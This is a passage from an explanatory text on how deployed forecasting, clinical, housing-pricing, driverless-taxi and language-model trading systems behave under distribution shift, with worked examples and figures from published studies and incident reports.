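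During the lockdown, French electricity demand on weekdays came to resemble demand on Saturdays, but forecasts that treated every weekday as a Saturday were too low. Combining the Saturday model with the others still helped, because the others forecast too much and the errors partly cancelled. Italy had locked down a week before France, and a correction based on Italian data cut the typical error on the first two days of the French lockdown period from 3,005 to 1,984 megawatts. By May the correction was making forecasts worse, because Italian demand had recovered faster than French demand.

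The best single method kept the shape of each effect but let its size change as new demand figures arrived. The researchers also set it to allow for an abrupt change at the start of the lockdown. They ran these tests afterwards and used measured temperatures instead of weather forecasts, so the method would probably have done somewhat worse in live use. The forecasts used at the time were about 5 per cent out for the first few weeks, and human experts had to correct them.

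### How quickly to forget the past

Engineers usually respond to a shift by retraining the model with newer data. Just after the shift there is very little new data, so they have to decide how much weight to give it.

Suppose a shop forecasts next month's demand for a product by averaging past months, and demand jumps from 100 units a month to 200. After one month at the new level, a 24-month average predicts (23 × 100 + 200)/24 ≈ 104, and a 3-month average predicts (2 × 100 + 200)/3 ≈ 133. Two months later, the 3-month average has reached 200, while the 24-month average is only at 112.5.

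The short average is worse when nothing has changed. If demand varies randomly from month to month with standard deviation σ, an average of n months has a random error of

σ/√n

The random error of the 3-month average is √(24/3) ≈ 2.8 times that of the 24-month average. If σ is 10 units, the errors are about 5.8 and 2.0 units, and with the 3-month average the shop has the larger error in every ordinary month.

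The short average also does badly if the jump was temporary. If demand falls back to 100 after three months, one month later the short average predicts 167, while the long one still predicts 112.5. Neither average shows whether a change is lasting or just a few weeks of panic buying. A buyer who knows why people are stockpiling has a better chance of telling, and usually has days to decide how much stock to order.

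### Sepsis alerts in 24 US hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment matters. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the health-records company Epic Systems, estimates each hospital patient's percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Michigan's hospital set the model to alert staff when that chance reached 6 per cent. Even if the estimates were perfectly accurate, 94 per cent of patients with exactly a 6 per cent chance would not develop sepsis in that time, so staff had to expect many false alarms.

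In April 2020 the hospital's nurses reported more alerts than they could handle. To check whether alerts had really increased, there and elsewhere, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, collected scores from 24 hospitals in four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020. They aligned the records by the date of the first Covid-19 case, applied the threshold of 6 at every hospital and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

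| Week, relative to the first Covid-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between three weeks before the first case and three weeks after it, daily alerts rose by 43 per cent while the number of patients fell by 35 per cent. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of the missing patients would have been fairly healthy, but their absence can't explain the whole change. Even if none of them would have set off an alert, there would have been only 953 alerts a day among 6,634 patients, or 14 per cent. The other 410 alerts a day had to come from a change in the patients who were there.

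Wong and colleagues point out that these patients were sicker on average. If that was the only cause of the extra alerts, this was an input shift, and those alerts may have been as accurate as the old ones. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) instead describe a relation shift, in which the pandemic fundamentally changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, and they call the alerts spurious. Infection causes fever, so fever is not a shortcut like the label on an X-ray, but in April 2020 a feverish patient was much more likely than before to have Covid-19.

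Both kinds of shift probably occurred, but the 24-hospital study cannot show how much each contributed, because its researchers didn't check which patients with alerts had sepsis. The published counts are therefore not enough to support the word "spurious". Karandeep Singh, who chaired the Michigan committee responsible for the model, is an author of both papers and gives both explanations in the university's account.

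The committee switched the sepsis alerts off between three and four weeks after the hospital admitted its first Covid-19 patient. It did not have to identify the kind of shift first, because even accurate alerts are a burden if there are more than staff can answer, and many hospitals' procedures for responding to a sepsis alert assume a bacterial infection.

Switching off the model was also reasonable because doctors and nurses could still look for sepsis themselves. They may not have lost much, because the model was already weak before the pandemic. In a separate study of Michigan patients from that earlier period, Wong and other researchers found that it missed two-thirds of those who developed sepsis, while producing alerts for 18 per cent of all patients.

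### Predicting admissions from the emergency department

In April 2020 the UK's National Health Service reported 57 per cent fewer emergency visits than a year earlier, and at Southampton General Hospital fewer people walked in with wounds and other injuries. In *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) trained a model on 40,309 of the hospital's earlier visits to predict at first assessment whether a patient would be admitted.

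The hospital admission model's AUROC fell from 0.856 before the pandemic to 0.826 during it, a small but statistically significant drop. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen admitted patient a higher score than a randomly chosen discharged one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The model's AUROC showed no detectable drop in the first few weeks of March, when the mix of patients was already changing.

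The errors that increased were false alarms, in which the model predicted admission for someone who went home. Precision, the share of predicted admissions that turn out to be right, improved over the same period because it also depends on how many patients need admission. Suppose a model catches 75 per cent of the patients who need a bed and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the others. If 30 patients in 100 need a bed, 62 per cent of its flags are right. If 50 in 100 need one and the false-alarm rate rises to 25 per cent, 75 per cent of its flags are right, even though the model has become worse at distinguishing patients who need a bed from those who don't.

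The Southampton patient population had clearly changed, which is an input shift. Duckworth and colleagues could not tell whether this shift alone lowered the AUROC or the relation between symptoms and admission had also changed, for example because doctors had changed whom they admitted.

A longer study shows that AUROC can also be misleading. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a similar model on visits to a hospital near Perth, Australia, in 2016 and 2017, then ran it on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. Its average AUROC was slightly higher in the later years than in training. But its estimate of how many beds the hospital would need, calculated by adding up the patients' chances of admission, went from almost exactly right in training to wrong by an average of 7.4 beds a day afterwards.

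The two results are compatible because AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients. The hospital saw about 208 patients a day. Adding 3.6 percentage points to every patient's predicted chance would leave the ranking unchanged but make the predicted total wrong by about 7.5 beds.

Retraining reduced the error to between 4.0 and 4.5 beds, and retraining every six months worked as well as every three. The error still grew over the years. Williams and colleagues suggest this was partly because each retraining also used all the earlier data, which would have diluted recent changes, as the shop's 24-month average did. The worst quarter was early 2022, when Western Australia had its first large Covid-19 wave.

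### Models that held up

Some models kept performing well during the pandemic. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested a model that detects 14 conditions in chest X-rays, using 239,235 images from a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. The model's average AUROC barely changed during the first Covid-19 wave, even though the disease affects the lungs. Their other experiments showed that an average over 14 conditions can hide a loss on one of them, so this result is good evidence about the model's overall performance but weaker evidence about any single diagnosis.

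Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied a model that predicts deaths in hospital within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They simulated a system that retrained the model whenever it detected a shift in the data. During the pandemic, the retrained model did better than the unchanged one. The best version was retrained on data from the previous 60 days, a period the researchers chose partly to allow for delays in recording deaths.

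These repairs were possible because the systems advised people who had weeks to notice a problem. EDF's experts corrected forecasts by hand while researchers worked on better models, and Michigan's nurses could complain to a committee that could switch off the alerts. On Qantas Flight 72, nobody had time to intervene, because passengers hit the ceiling within two seconds of the computer's error.

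### Detecting a shift without knowing its effect

Engineers often monitor a model's inputs because the right answers arrive late. A bank, for example, may learn that a card payment was fraudulent only when the customer complains, and that a loan was bad only months after making it. An input monitor raises an alarm when recent inputs differ from the training data. In the X-ray study, such a monitor detected the arrival of Covid-19, but late. It also needed a lot of data. In one test with 500 images, it never detected even a large increase in the share of male patients, and with 4,000 images it did so only once the increase reached 40 per cent.

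An alarm that inputs have changed does not show whether the model has become less accurate. In the X-ray study, the monitor detected a real change that had little effect on the model's accuracy. Several other papers report the same mismatch. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) describes a model tested on tissue images from two outside sites. Both sets of images differed greatly from those at the model's home site, but the model lost much accuracy on only one of them. In *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026), an input monitor flagged 43 per cent of the data when a radio model was working normally, but only 13 per cent when its errors had grown severely.

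Severe shifts are not always easier to detect than mild ones. In *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models that classify computer programs on code with unfamiliar syntax. Accuracy fell by 12.6 to 15.7 percentage points, but the detectors they tried all scored below 0.59 AUROC at telling the new programs from the old, where guessing would score 0.5.

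In *Severe but Harmless*, Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026) show that a larger shift in the data can come with smaller forecasting errors. They tested two general-purpose forecasting models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, on traffic data. They measured each shift as the average distance between the two sets of readings. On San Diego roads, the change from weekdays to weekends was the smallest of three shifts, at 55 vehicles per quarter-hour, but it raised Chronos-2's average error by 29 per cent and TimesFM's by 8 per cent. The change from rush hour to quieter hours was the largest, at 142 vehicles per quarter-hour, and both models' errors fell by about a third.

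Both models subtract the average from recent readings and divide by their spread before forecasting, then reverse these steps afterwards. For any positive number a and any number b, this gives

forecast(a × readings + b) = a × forecast(readings) + b

If every reading rises by 100 vehicles, the measured shift is 100, but the forecast also rises by 100, so the error stays the same. The models presumably did worse because the pattern of traffic over the day changed, which this measure does not capture. Almost all of the increase in Chronos-2's error came on Saturdays, when its error rose by 67 per cent, compared with 2 per cent on Sundays.

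Whether a shift counts as harmless also depends on how one measures error. Fewer cars use the road in quiet hours, so the same percentage error amounts to fewer vehicles. Measured as a share of traffic, Chronos-2's error rose by 63 per cent. Across all nine shifts in the study, larger ones tended to reduce accuracy less, but the pattern was weak enough that it could be due to chance. The evidence covers only two models and one kind of data.

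Engineers also have to find out what caused the alarm. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) consider a music service that predicts which subscribers will cancel. Recorded listening may drop because people have lost interest, or because a software fault prevents listeners from being matched to their records and zeros are filled in instead. The inputs look alike in both cases, but the model may need retraining if people have lost interest, whereas a fault has to be fixed in the software.

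Assuming the wrong cause for a change in the data can make an estimate of a model's accuracy worse than assuming no change. Leest and colleagues tested a standard method that estimates a model's current accuracy by assuming that the inputs have changed but their relationship to the outcome has not. When people's behaviour had changed, the estimate was within 0.01 of the true accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the records were broken, it was off by 0.16, while assuming no change would have been off by 0.09.

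A monitor is still useful. Kore and colleagues suggest using its alarm to decide when to pay experts to check a fresh sample of cases, which would measure the model's accuracy directly.

### Zillow Offers

The US property website Zillow had long published automatic estimates of house values. A wrong estimate cost Zillow little, because nobody had to buy or sell at that price. In 2018 it started Zillow Offers, which bought houses directly from their owners, repaired them and resold them a few months later. A forecast of the resale price now determined how much Zillow paid.

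On 2 November 2021, Zillow announced that it would close its home-buying business. It had written down the value of its houses by $304 million in the third quarter, and the business lost about $880 million before tax for the year. Zillow also cut about a quarter of its staff.

Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices, which he said were far less predictable than the company had expected. US prices were rising at nearly 20 per cent a year in the summer of 2021, before growth slowed. If a model expected a $400,000 house to gain 6 per cent before resale and the house gained only 2 per cent, Zillow would receive $16,000 less than planned, enough to wipe out a thin profit margin. This would be a relation shift, because a house with the same recent price history now called for a lower forecast.

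The other explanation is that Zillow's managers chose to pay more. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2021 that executives had worried earlier that year about buying too few houses and falling behind a rival, Opendoor. In an effort called Project Ketchup, they raised offers above what the company's pricing system had suggested. Shareholders who sued Zillow made similar allegations. To the extent this is right, the losses came from a business decision rather than distribution shift.

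Opendoor bought about 15,000 houses in the third quarter of 2021, more than Zillow, and took no comparable write-down, so the slowdown alone doesn't explain why Zillow did so badly. A year later, when prices in many cities were falling, Opendoor lost $928 million in a single quarter. A turn in the market can therefore cause heavy losses in this kind of business without anything like Project Ketchup, but Zillow's own decisions probably made its 2021 losses much worse.

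Adverse selection would have added to the losses under either explanation, because owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high than one that is too low. Suppose Zillow makes offers on 300 houses worth $400,000 each. A third of the offers are $20,000 too low, a third are exactly right and a third are $20,000 too high, so the average offer is correct. If 10 per cent of owners accept the low offers, 30 per cent accept the correct ones and 60 per cent accept the high ones, Zillow buys 100 houses and overpays by an average of $10,000.

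Now suppose that the market weakens, or managers raise offers, so that every offer is $20,000 higher relative to the house's value. The errors become zero, $20,000 and $40,000, and perhaps 30, 60 and 80 per cent of owners accept. Zillow buys 170 houses and overpays by an average of about $26,000. The total overpayment rises from $1 million to $4.4 million because the offers are higher relative to value and more owners accept them.

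Zillow's purchases rose from 3,805 houses in the second quarter of 2021 to 9,680 in the third. Either explanation would account for this, but a sudden rise in acceptances was a reason to check whether the offers were too high.

A house purchase takes weeks, so Zillow's staff had far more time to act than a pilot or a share trader. But they learned whether they had paid too much only when they resold the house months later, and by then the company had bought thousands more. Zillow stopped signing new purchase contracts in October 2021 but still had to complete the purchases it had already agreed to. In November it expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mainly on those houses.

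## Driverless taxis in situations their fallbacks did not fit

A driverless taxi often has only seconds to respond to a problem but, unlike an airliner, it can stop and wait for help. In San Francisco on 20 December 2025, a power cut caused so many Waymo cars to wait for help at once that they blocked buses and fire crews. In the same city on 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath it. Waiting for help and pulling over are both sensible fallbacks, but they didn't suit these situations.

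### How a driverless taxi decides what to do

A driverless taxi combines learned and hand-written parts. Its cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, scan the surroundings. Perception software detects and tracks objects such as cars and pedestrians. A prediction model then estimates where each one will go next. In Cruise's cars, this model was a deep neural network fitted to data. A planner then chooses a path using a map that labels the lanes and their edges.

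Driverless taxis follow fixed rules when something goes wrong. Cruise sorted malfunctions into five levels of severity. At the mildest level, the car finished its shift and then went for repair. At the third, it pulled over somewhere safe, and at the fifth, it braked to a stop in its lane. Cruise had separate rules for collisions.

Another fallback is for the software to send a request to remote staff when its confidence is low, so that a person can confirm or correct the car's planned action. Remote staff have an easier task than the pilots in the earlier cases did, because the car can stand still until they understand the problem. But this works only if someone is free to answer and the car has stopped where it does no harm.

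### The power cut of 20 December 2025

A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark over a wide area. Some Waymo cars stopped before junctions with their hazard lights blinking, and others stopped in the middle of junctions.

Waymo gave its explanation three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). It had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, a junction where drivers stop and take turns. But the cars also sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that they should go. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution when it had few cars on the road, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them.

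Waymo's cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day, by the company's count. That is good evidence that they could handle a dark light, but it doesn't show how long they waited first. According to a later disclosure quoted in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes, about two per car. The stops totalled at least 53 hours. In 96 per cent of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and in most of the others someone had to retrieve it. SFCTA, the county transport authority, counted at least 63 such retrievals, though it also wrote that over 1,500 cars had stalled, mistaking the number of stops for the number of cars.

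Some of the stopped cars got in the way of emergency crews. The first fire crew to reach the burning substation had to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews. Another car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. A third blocked a fire crew on Grant Avenue, and the mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Waymo's chief executive about it at 5:46 p.m., according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

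The mayor was texting because Waymo's emergency hotline was also overloaded. Over about five hours, the city's emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. Waymo later told the city that the surge in requests from the cars had slowed the hotline too, so the first fallback and its backup failed for the same reason. There had been a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times during another emergency without getting an effective response.

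Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m., but the city received most reports of trouble between 6 and 8 p.m. Halting new rides did not clear the cars already on the street, a problem that a stock exchange does not face when it halts trading.

SFMTA says it is hard to measure how much the cars added to the disruption, because a power cut of that size would have jammed the streets anyway and its staff were too busy to record every stalled car. The agency identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Calls to the emergency number rose by about 40 per cent, but the large majority of them had nothing to do with driverless cars.

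### A queue of questions

The number of remote staff needed depends on how often the cars ask for help:

staff busy = cars × questions per car per minute × minutes per question

Suppose 500 cars each send one question every ten minutes, and each question takes a person 30 seconds to answer. That keeps 500 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 25 people busy. If each car sends one question a minute, it takes 250 people.

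On an ordinary day, cars need help mostly independently of one another, so the number of busy staff stays close to 25, with a standard deviation of about five. A company with 40 staff would almost never keep a car waiting, and months of records would make 40 seem enough.

In a power cut, those 40 people can answer 80 questions a minute, so each of the 500 cars gets an answer about every six minutes. Answering takes half a minute and driving to the next dark traffic light takes another half, so the car spends the other five minutes or so waiting. At any moment, about 420 cars are waiting, 40 are getting an answer and 40 are moving. These numbers are invented, and the real cars did much better, but a fleet can come close to a standstill in this way even though no single car has met anything it can't handle.

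For each car this was an input shift. Dark traffic lights became far more common, but the right way to cross an intersection with one had not changed. The design assumption that failed was that the cars would need help at different times, so the staff could keep up. There was probably an endogenous shift too, because stopped cars became new obstacles for other cars. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. It adds that clearing such a jam may mean moving certain cars first, which is hard if the system treats each car as independent.

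Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies driverless car safety, called the episode a failure of operational management, according to Fortune. That seems right, since the company could have worked out the staffing problem in advance without knowing when the power would fail.

### What Waymo and the authorities changed

Employing 250 people when a normal day requires only 25 would be expensive. It would be cheaper for cars to request confirmation less often. In the example, if they requested it at only one dark traffic light in ten, 25 staff would be enough again. Waymo took this approach with a software update that gives cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". But remote staff will no longer catch mistakes at junctions where the car doesn't request confirmation. Waymo's announcement included no test results for the change.

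Waymo also told a city hearing in March 2026 that it could now send instructions directly to its cars during a widespread power cut, according to Wang's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). It apologised for the disruption but would not say how many remote staff it had per car or how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic. In January it had refused even to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Without the staffing ratio, outsiders can't do the calculation above for the real fleet.

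The city asked the state to require emergency plans that scale with a company's fleet, exercises to test them, and public data on stops. In September the state regulator issued a proposed decision in its review of rules for driverless passenger services (CPUC, *Track 1A Decision*, 2026). A federal lawmaker also proposed standards intended to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency crews (Pho, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, 2026).

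### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

The Cruise car did harm by moving, unlike the cars in San Francisco's power cut, which did harm by staying where they were. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause, and published both reports (Cruise, 2024). Exponent relied on data from Cruise, which redacted many technical details.

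At about 9:29 p.m., a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal, throwing her into the Cruise car's lane.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane. Braking after this moment can't prevent a collision |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer right |
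| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again to pull over |
| 5.8 | The software registers a fault because one wheel is turning differently from the others, and orders an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

Exponent thought that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. But an attentive driver would have known that the car had struck something and not have driven on without looking.

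The car's software detected the collision but misclassified a frontal impact as a side impact. It inferred the location of the impact from the object's tracked position just before contact. By then, the lidar sensors supplying this position were detecting only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.

Cruise's collision rules required an emergency stop after a frontal impact like this one. After a side impact, they required a milder response, stopping in the outermost lane. Moving out of traffic after a scrape with another vehicle makes a second crash less likely, but the side-impact rule was designed on the assumption that nobody was under the car. The software briefly detected the pedestrian's legs while she was under the car, but did not identify or track them.

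The car was already in the outermost lane, where the rule required it to be, but the edge of that lane was mislabelled on the map. Without this second error, the car would presumably have stayed where it was despite the first.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. In that sense the car pulled over as designed, but it was using false information about where the pedestrian was. The flight computers on Qantas Flight 72 similarly pitched the aircraft down in response to false angle-of-attack data. The car stopped only because dragging her had disturbed a wheel, and the software treated the disturbance as a malfunction.

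Remote staff could not have prevented the second movement, which began a twentieth of a second after the first stop. According to notes from Cruise's internal review, one remote operator saw the car "already pulling over to the side".

Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian before one of them hit and dragged one. That record was some evidence that the cars avoided pedestrians, but it couldn't show what they would do after hitting one, because they never had. All the cars had the same weakness, and Cruise's recall in November 2023 covered 950 vehicles, according to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. California had already suspended the company's driverless permit, alleging that Cruise had not told officials about the dragging.

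### Crash rates of driverless taxis and human drivers

Judging whether driverless taxis are more dangerous than human drivers requires crash rates over a long distance, because a stalled car or one terrible collision is not enough evidence. Waymo publishes these rates for its own cars, which had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
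|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

In the first row, Waymo's cars were in about three serious crashes, while human drivers covering the same distance would have been in about 58. Luck could have lowered such a small count, but even if the expected number were nine, Waymo's rate would still be about 85 per cent below the human rate.

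Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with the federal government, regardless of fault, and human drivers' crashes from police records in the same cities. It adjusts the human rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Location matters because the human rate for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo also raises the human injury-crash rate on the assumption that 32 per cent of these crashes are never reported to the police. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be about 74 per cent lower.

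The comparison covers ordinary streets, not freeways, and the human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so the gap would be smaller against sober, attentive drivers. Waymo has an interest in the result, but it identifies the reports it used so that other researchers can repeat the calculation. The gap is too large for these problems to explain easily, and the evidence is strong that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on city streets than human drivers do.

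But the figures leave out most of what went wrong in the power cut. Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car, to match the way police count human crashes, so delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes does not change its crash rates. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a CNN investigation which found that the cars may reduce many of the risks of human driving while creating new ones, such as disruption to emergency services.

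### Why a good average says little about shared failures

Suppose that a city has 1,000 driverless taxis, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of blocking a road on a given day, so that on average one car a day blocks a road. If the failures are independent, six or more should happen on the same day only about once in five years, and a small recovery crew can cope. If all the failures have the same cause, the average is still one a day, but no car blocks a road for 999 days and then all 1,000 do on the next day.

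A long driving record is also much weaker evidence about shared failures than about independent ones. If 1,000 cars have run for five years without a certain failure, they have 5,000 car-years of experience. By the same calculation as for the Airbus fleet, this shows with 95 per cent confidence that the rate of independent failures is below about 3 per 5,000 car-years. For a failure that strikes the whole fleet at once, such as one caused by a power cut or an earthquake, the record amounts to only five years, because adding cars does not add more of these events. It can therefore rule out only rates above about 3/5 a year, or once in 20 months.

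A failure shared by the whole fleet could in principle be far worse than a traffic jam. Waymo's figures imply that its cars have avoided about 55 serious crashes. A faulty software update that caused 55 such crashes before anyone could stop the fleet would cancel that benefit. Nothing of the kind has happened, but crash rates to date can't show how unlikely it is.

Cars that share a weakness will fail at the same time only if they also share a trigger, such as a power cut or a lost network connection. All 950 Cruise vehicles could have dragged somebody, but only one met the rare circumstances that made it do so. An advantage of shared software is that one good repair improves every car, whereas human drivers mostly have to learn from their own mistakes.

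### Other failures across a fleet in 2026

The closest parallel to San Francisco's power cut came in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026. Between 80 and 100 driverless taxis run by the technology company Baidu stopped on main roads, according to 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Phoenix news site. Several vehicles behind them could not stop in time and hit them. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours, and neither the emergency button nor the car's telephone brought effective help. Police reported no injuries.

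Phoenix attributes the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's servers, which triggered a rule to stop on the spot. This is plausible, and one passenger said customer service had blamed a network fault. But the police gave only a preliminary finding of a system failure, and by September Baidu had not published the cause, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). If Phoenix is right, extra remote staff would not have helped much, because the cars could not reach them. A draft Chinese national standard completed in June would require a car's on-board system to handle a poor connection or a failure of remote help. Baidu's service returned in August, but only in outlying districts.

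Waymo's cars got stuck in San Francisco again on 4 July, when dozens sat in heavy traffic after a fireworks display. Some ran out of power and had to wait for tow trucks, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. The fireworks, unlike the power cut, were scheduled. The mayor then asked the state for standards covering major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

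Waymo's cars shared a weakness in freeway construction zones, though they did not all encounter it at once. In May a passenger described a Waymo car driving through cones in a freeway construction zone and speeding away from the police. Waymo stopped using freeways and updated its software during a six-week recall (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*). The cars were due back on Bay Area freeways around the start of August. On 17 November the state ordered them off California's freeways after more trouble in construction zones on Highway 101 (KTVU, 2026, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*). The update evidently did not cover every layout of cones and closed lanes that the cars would meet.

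A day later, heavy rain flooded streets around San Francisco. Waymo had reduced its fleet beforehand based on the forecast, then paused the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. One car still blocked a flooded junction and the water disabled another, but the smaller fleet meant fewer cars could block roads or need help. A power cut comes without such warning, so the company has to deal with however many cars are already out.

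## Trading agents built on language models

Trading firms that rely on the same few AI models could fail together, as a fleet of taxis with the same software can. Companies train large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, on enormous amounts of text, first to predict the next word and then to follow instructions and work through problems. A trading agent is a program that lets one of these models buy and sell.

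Few firms had given language-model trading agents much authority by late 2026, so most of the evidence on how these agents fail comes from experiments and simulated markets rather than real crashes.

### From a headline to an order

A language model only produces text. A second program, which engineers call the harness, connects it to the market. A typical agent works in a loop:

1. The harness collects headlines, prices and the agent's current holdings, and puts them into a written prompt with the firm's instructions.
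2. The model writes out its reasoning.
3. The model finishes with a decision in a fixed format, such as "sell, 2,000 shares, at $41.50 or more".
4. The harness checks the order against the firm's limits and sends it to a broker or an exchange.
5. The harness adds the result to the next prompt.

Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, built a simulated share market for trading agents based on language models. Lopez-Lira's slides on the work include a real headline about two US health insurers, "Cigna Calls Off Humana Pursuit, Plans Big Stock Buyback". When asked what this meant for Humana, the model answered that the shares could fall because investors might lose the extra money a buyer would have paid. A program that adds up scores for words, like the one some people blamed for the 2013 crash, might have counted "big stock buyback" as good news for Humana, although Cigna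 was planning to buy back its own shares.

However, nobody can list the agent's rules. According to the slides, trading of this kind has no clear rules or objective function (a single number for the program to maximise). Models also usually generate words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different orders. Writing out reasoning takes seconds, which is far too slow to compete with high-frequency traders, though a firm can run thousands of copies at once.

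The harness can still contain hand-written rules. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June record a discussion of "execution boundaries", controls that separate the model's reasoning from the actions other software carries out. A rule that blocks any position above $500 million applies regardless of the model's reasoning. A similar limit would have saved Knight Capital most of the money it lost.

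### How far firms used them by late 2026

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in *Agents of change* (June 2026) that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly.

The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, another UK regulator, surveyed firms across finance. In results from October 2026, 80 per cent of firms that answered the full survey used agents to support decisions that people still controlled. Forty-six per cent used agents that could act within set restrictions, 22 per cent used agents with "conditional autonomy", and 2 per cent used agents with broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). These figures aren't specific to trading, and each firm counts once, however much money its agents control.

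Lopez-Lira's slides mention a portfolio based on language models with $50 million under management. That is a tiny fraction of what quantitative funds managed even in 2007.

### The case for general models

The case for general models is that broad training covers more events, and that a model that can reason can work out how to respond to the rest. The data used to fit a program to AP's past headlines may not have included a false one. A language model's training text includes reports of hacked Twitter accounts, guides to AP's house style and probably many articles about the 2013 hoax itself, so the model could reasonably wait for confirmation before selling.

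Research outside finance gives this argument some support. In 2020 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tested models that had first trained on large amounts of general text and then learned a task from examples. When the test text came from different sources than those examples, the models' accuracy fell much less than that of older, narrower models. But in 2022 Alex Fang and colleagues found that a similar advantage in models that match images with text came mainly from more diverse training data. That resembles the success of some weather models with the Dubai rain. A general model could still fail on an event unlike anything in its training text.

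Reasoning can't supply missing facts. During the Flash Crash, experienced traders couldn't tell whether the prices they saw were errors, and a language model with the same information would have faced the same uncertainty.

Early trading agents also have a discouraging record. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) tested published strategies on more than 100 shares over about two decades. Most of the strategies' reported advantage disappeared. The agents were too cautious when markets rose and too aggressive when they fell, which led to heavy losses. Newer models may well do better, but training on a wide range of text isn't enough to make a general model a robust trader.

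### When many firms use similar models

Central bankers worry more about what happens when many firms use these agents. Breeden warned that agents could make markets more volatile in a crisis if they "respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers". This could happen through a shared mistake, such as misreading a central-bank statement, or through a sensible response, such as the cuts in risk that deepened the funds' losses in August 2007.

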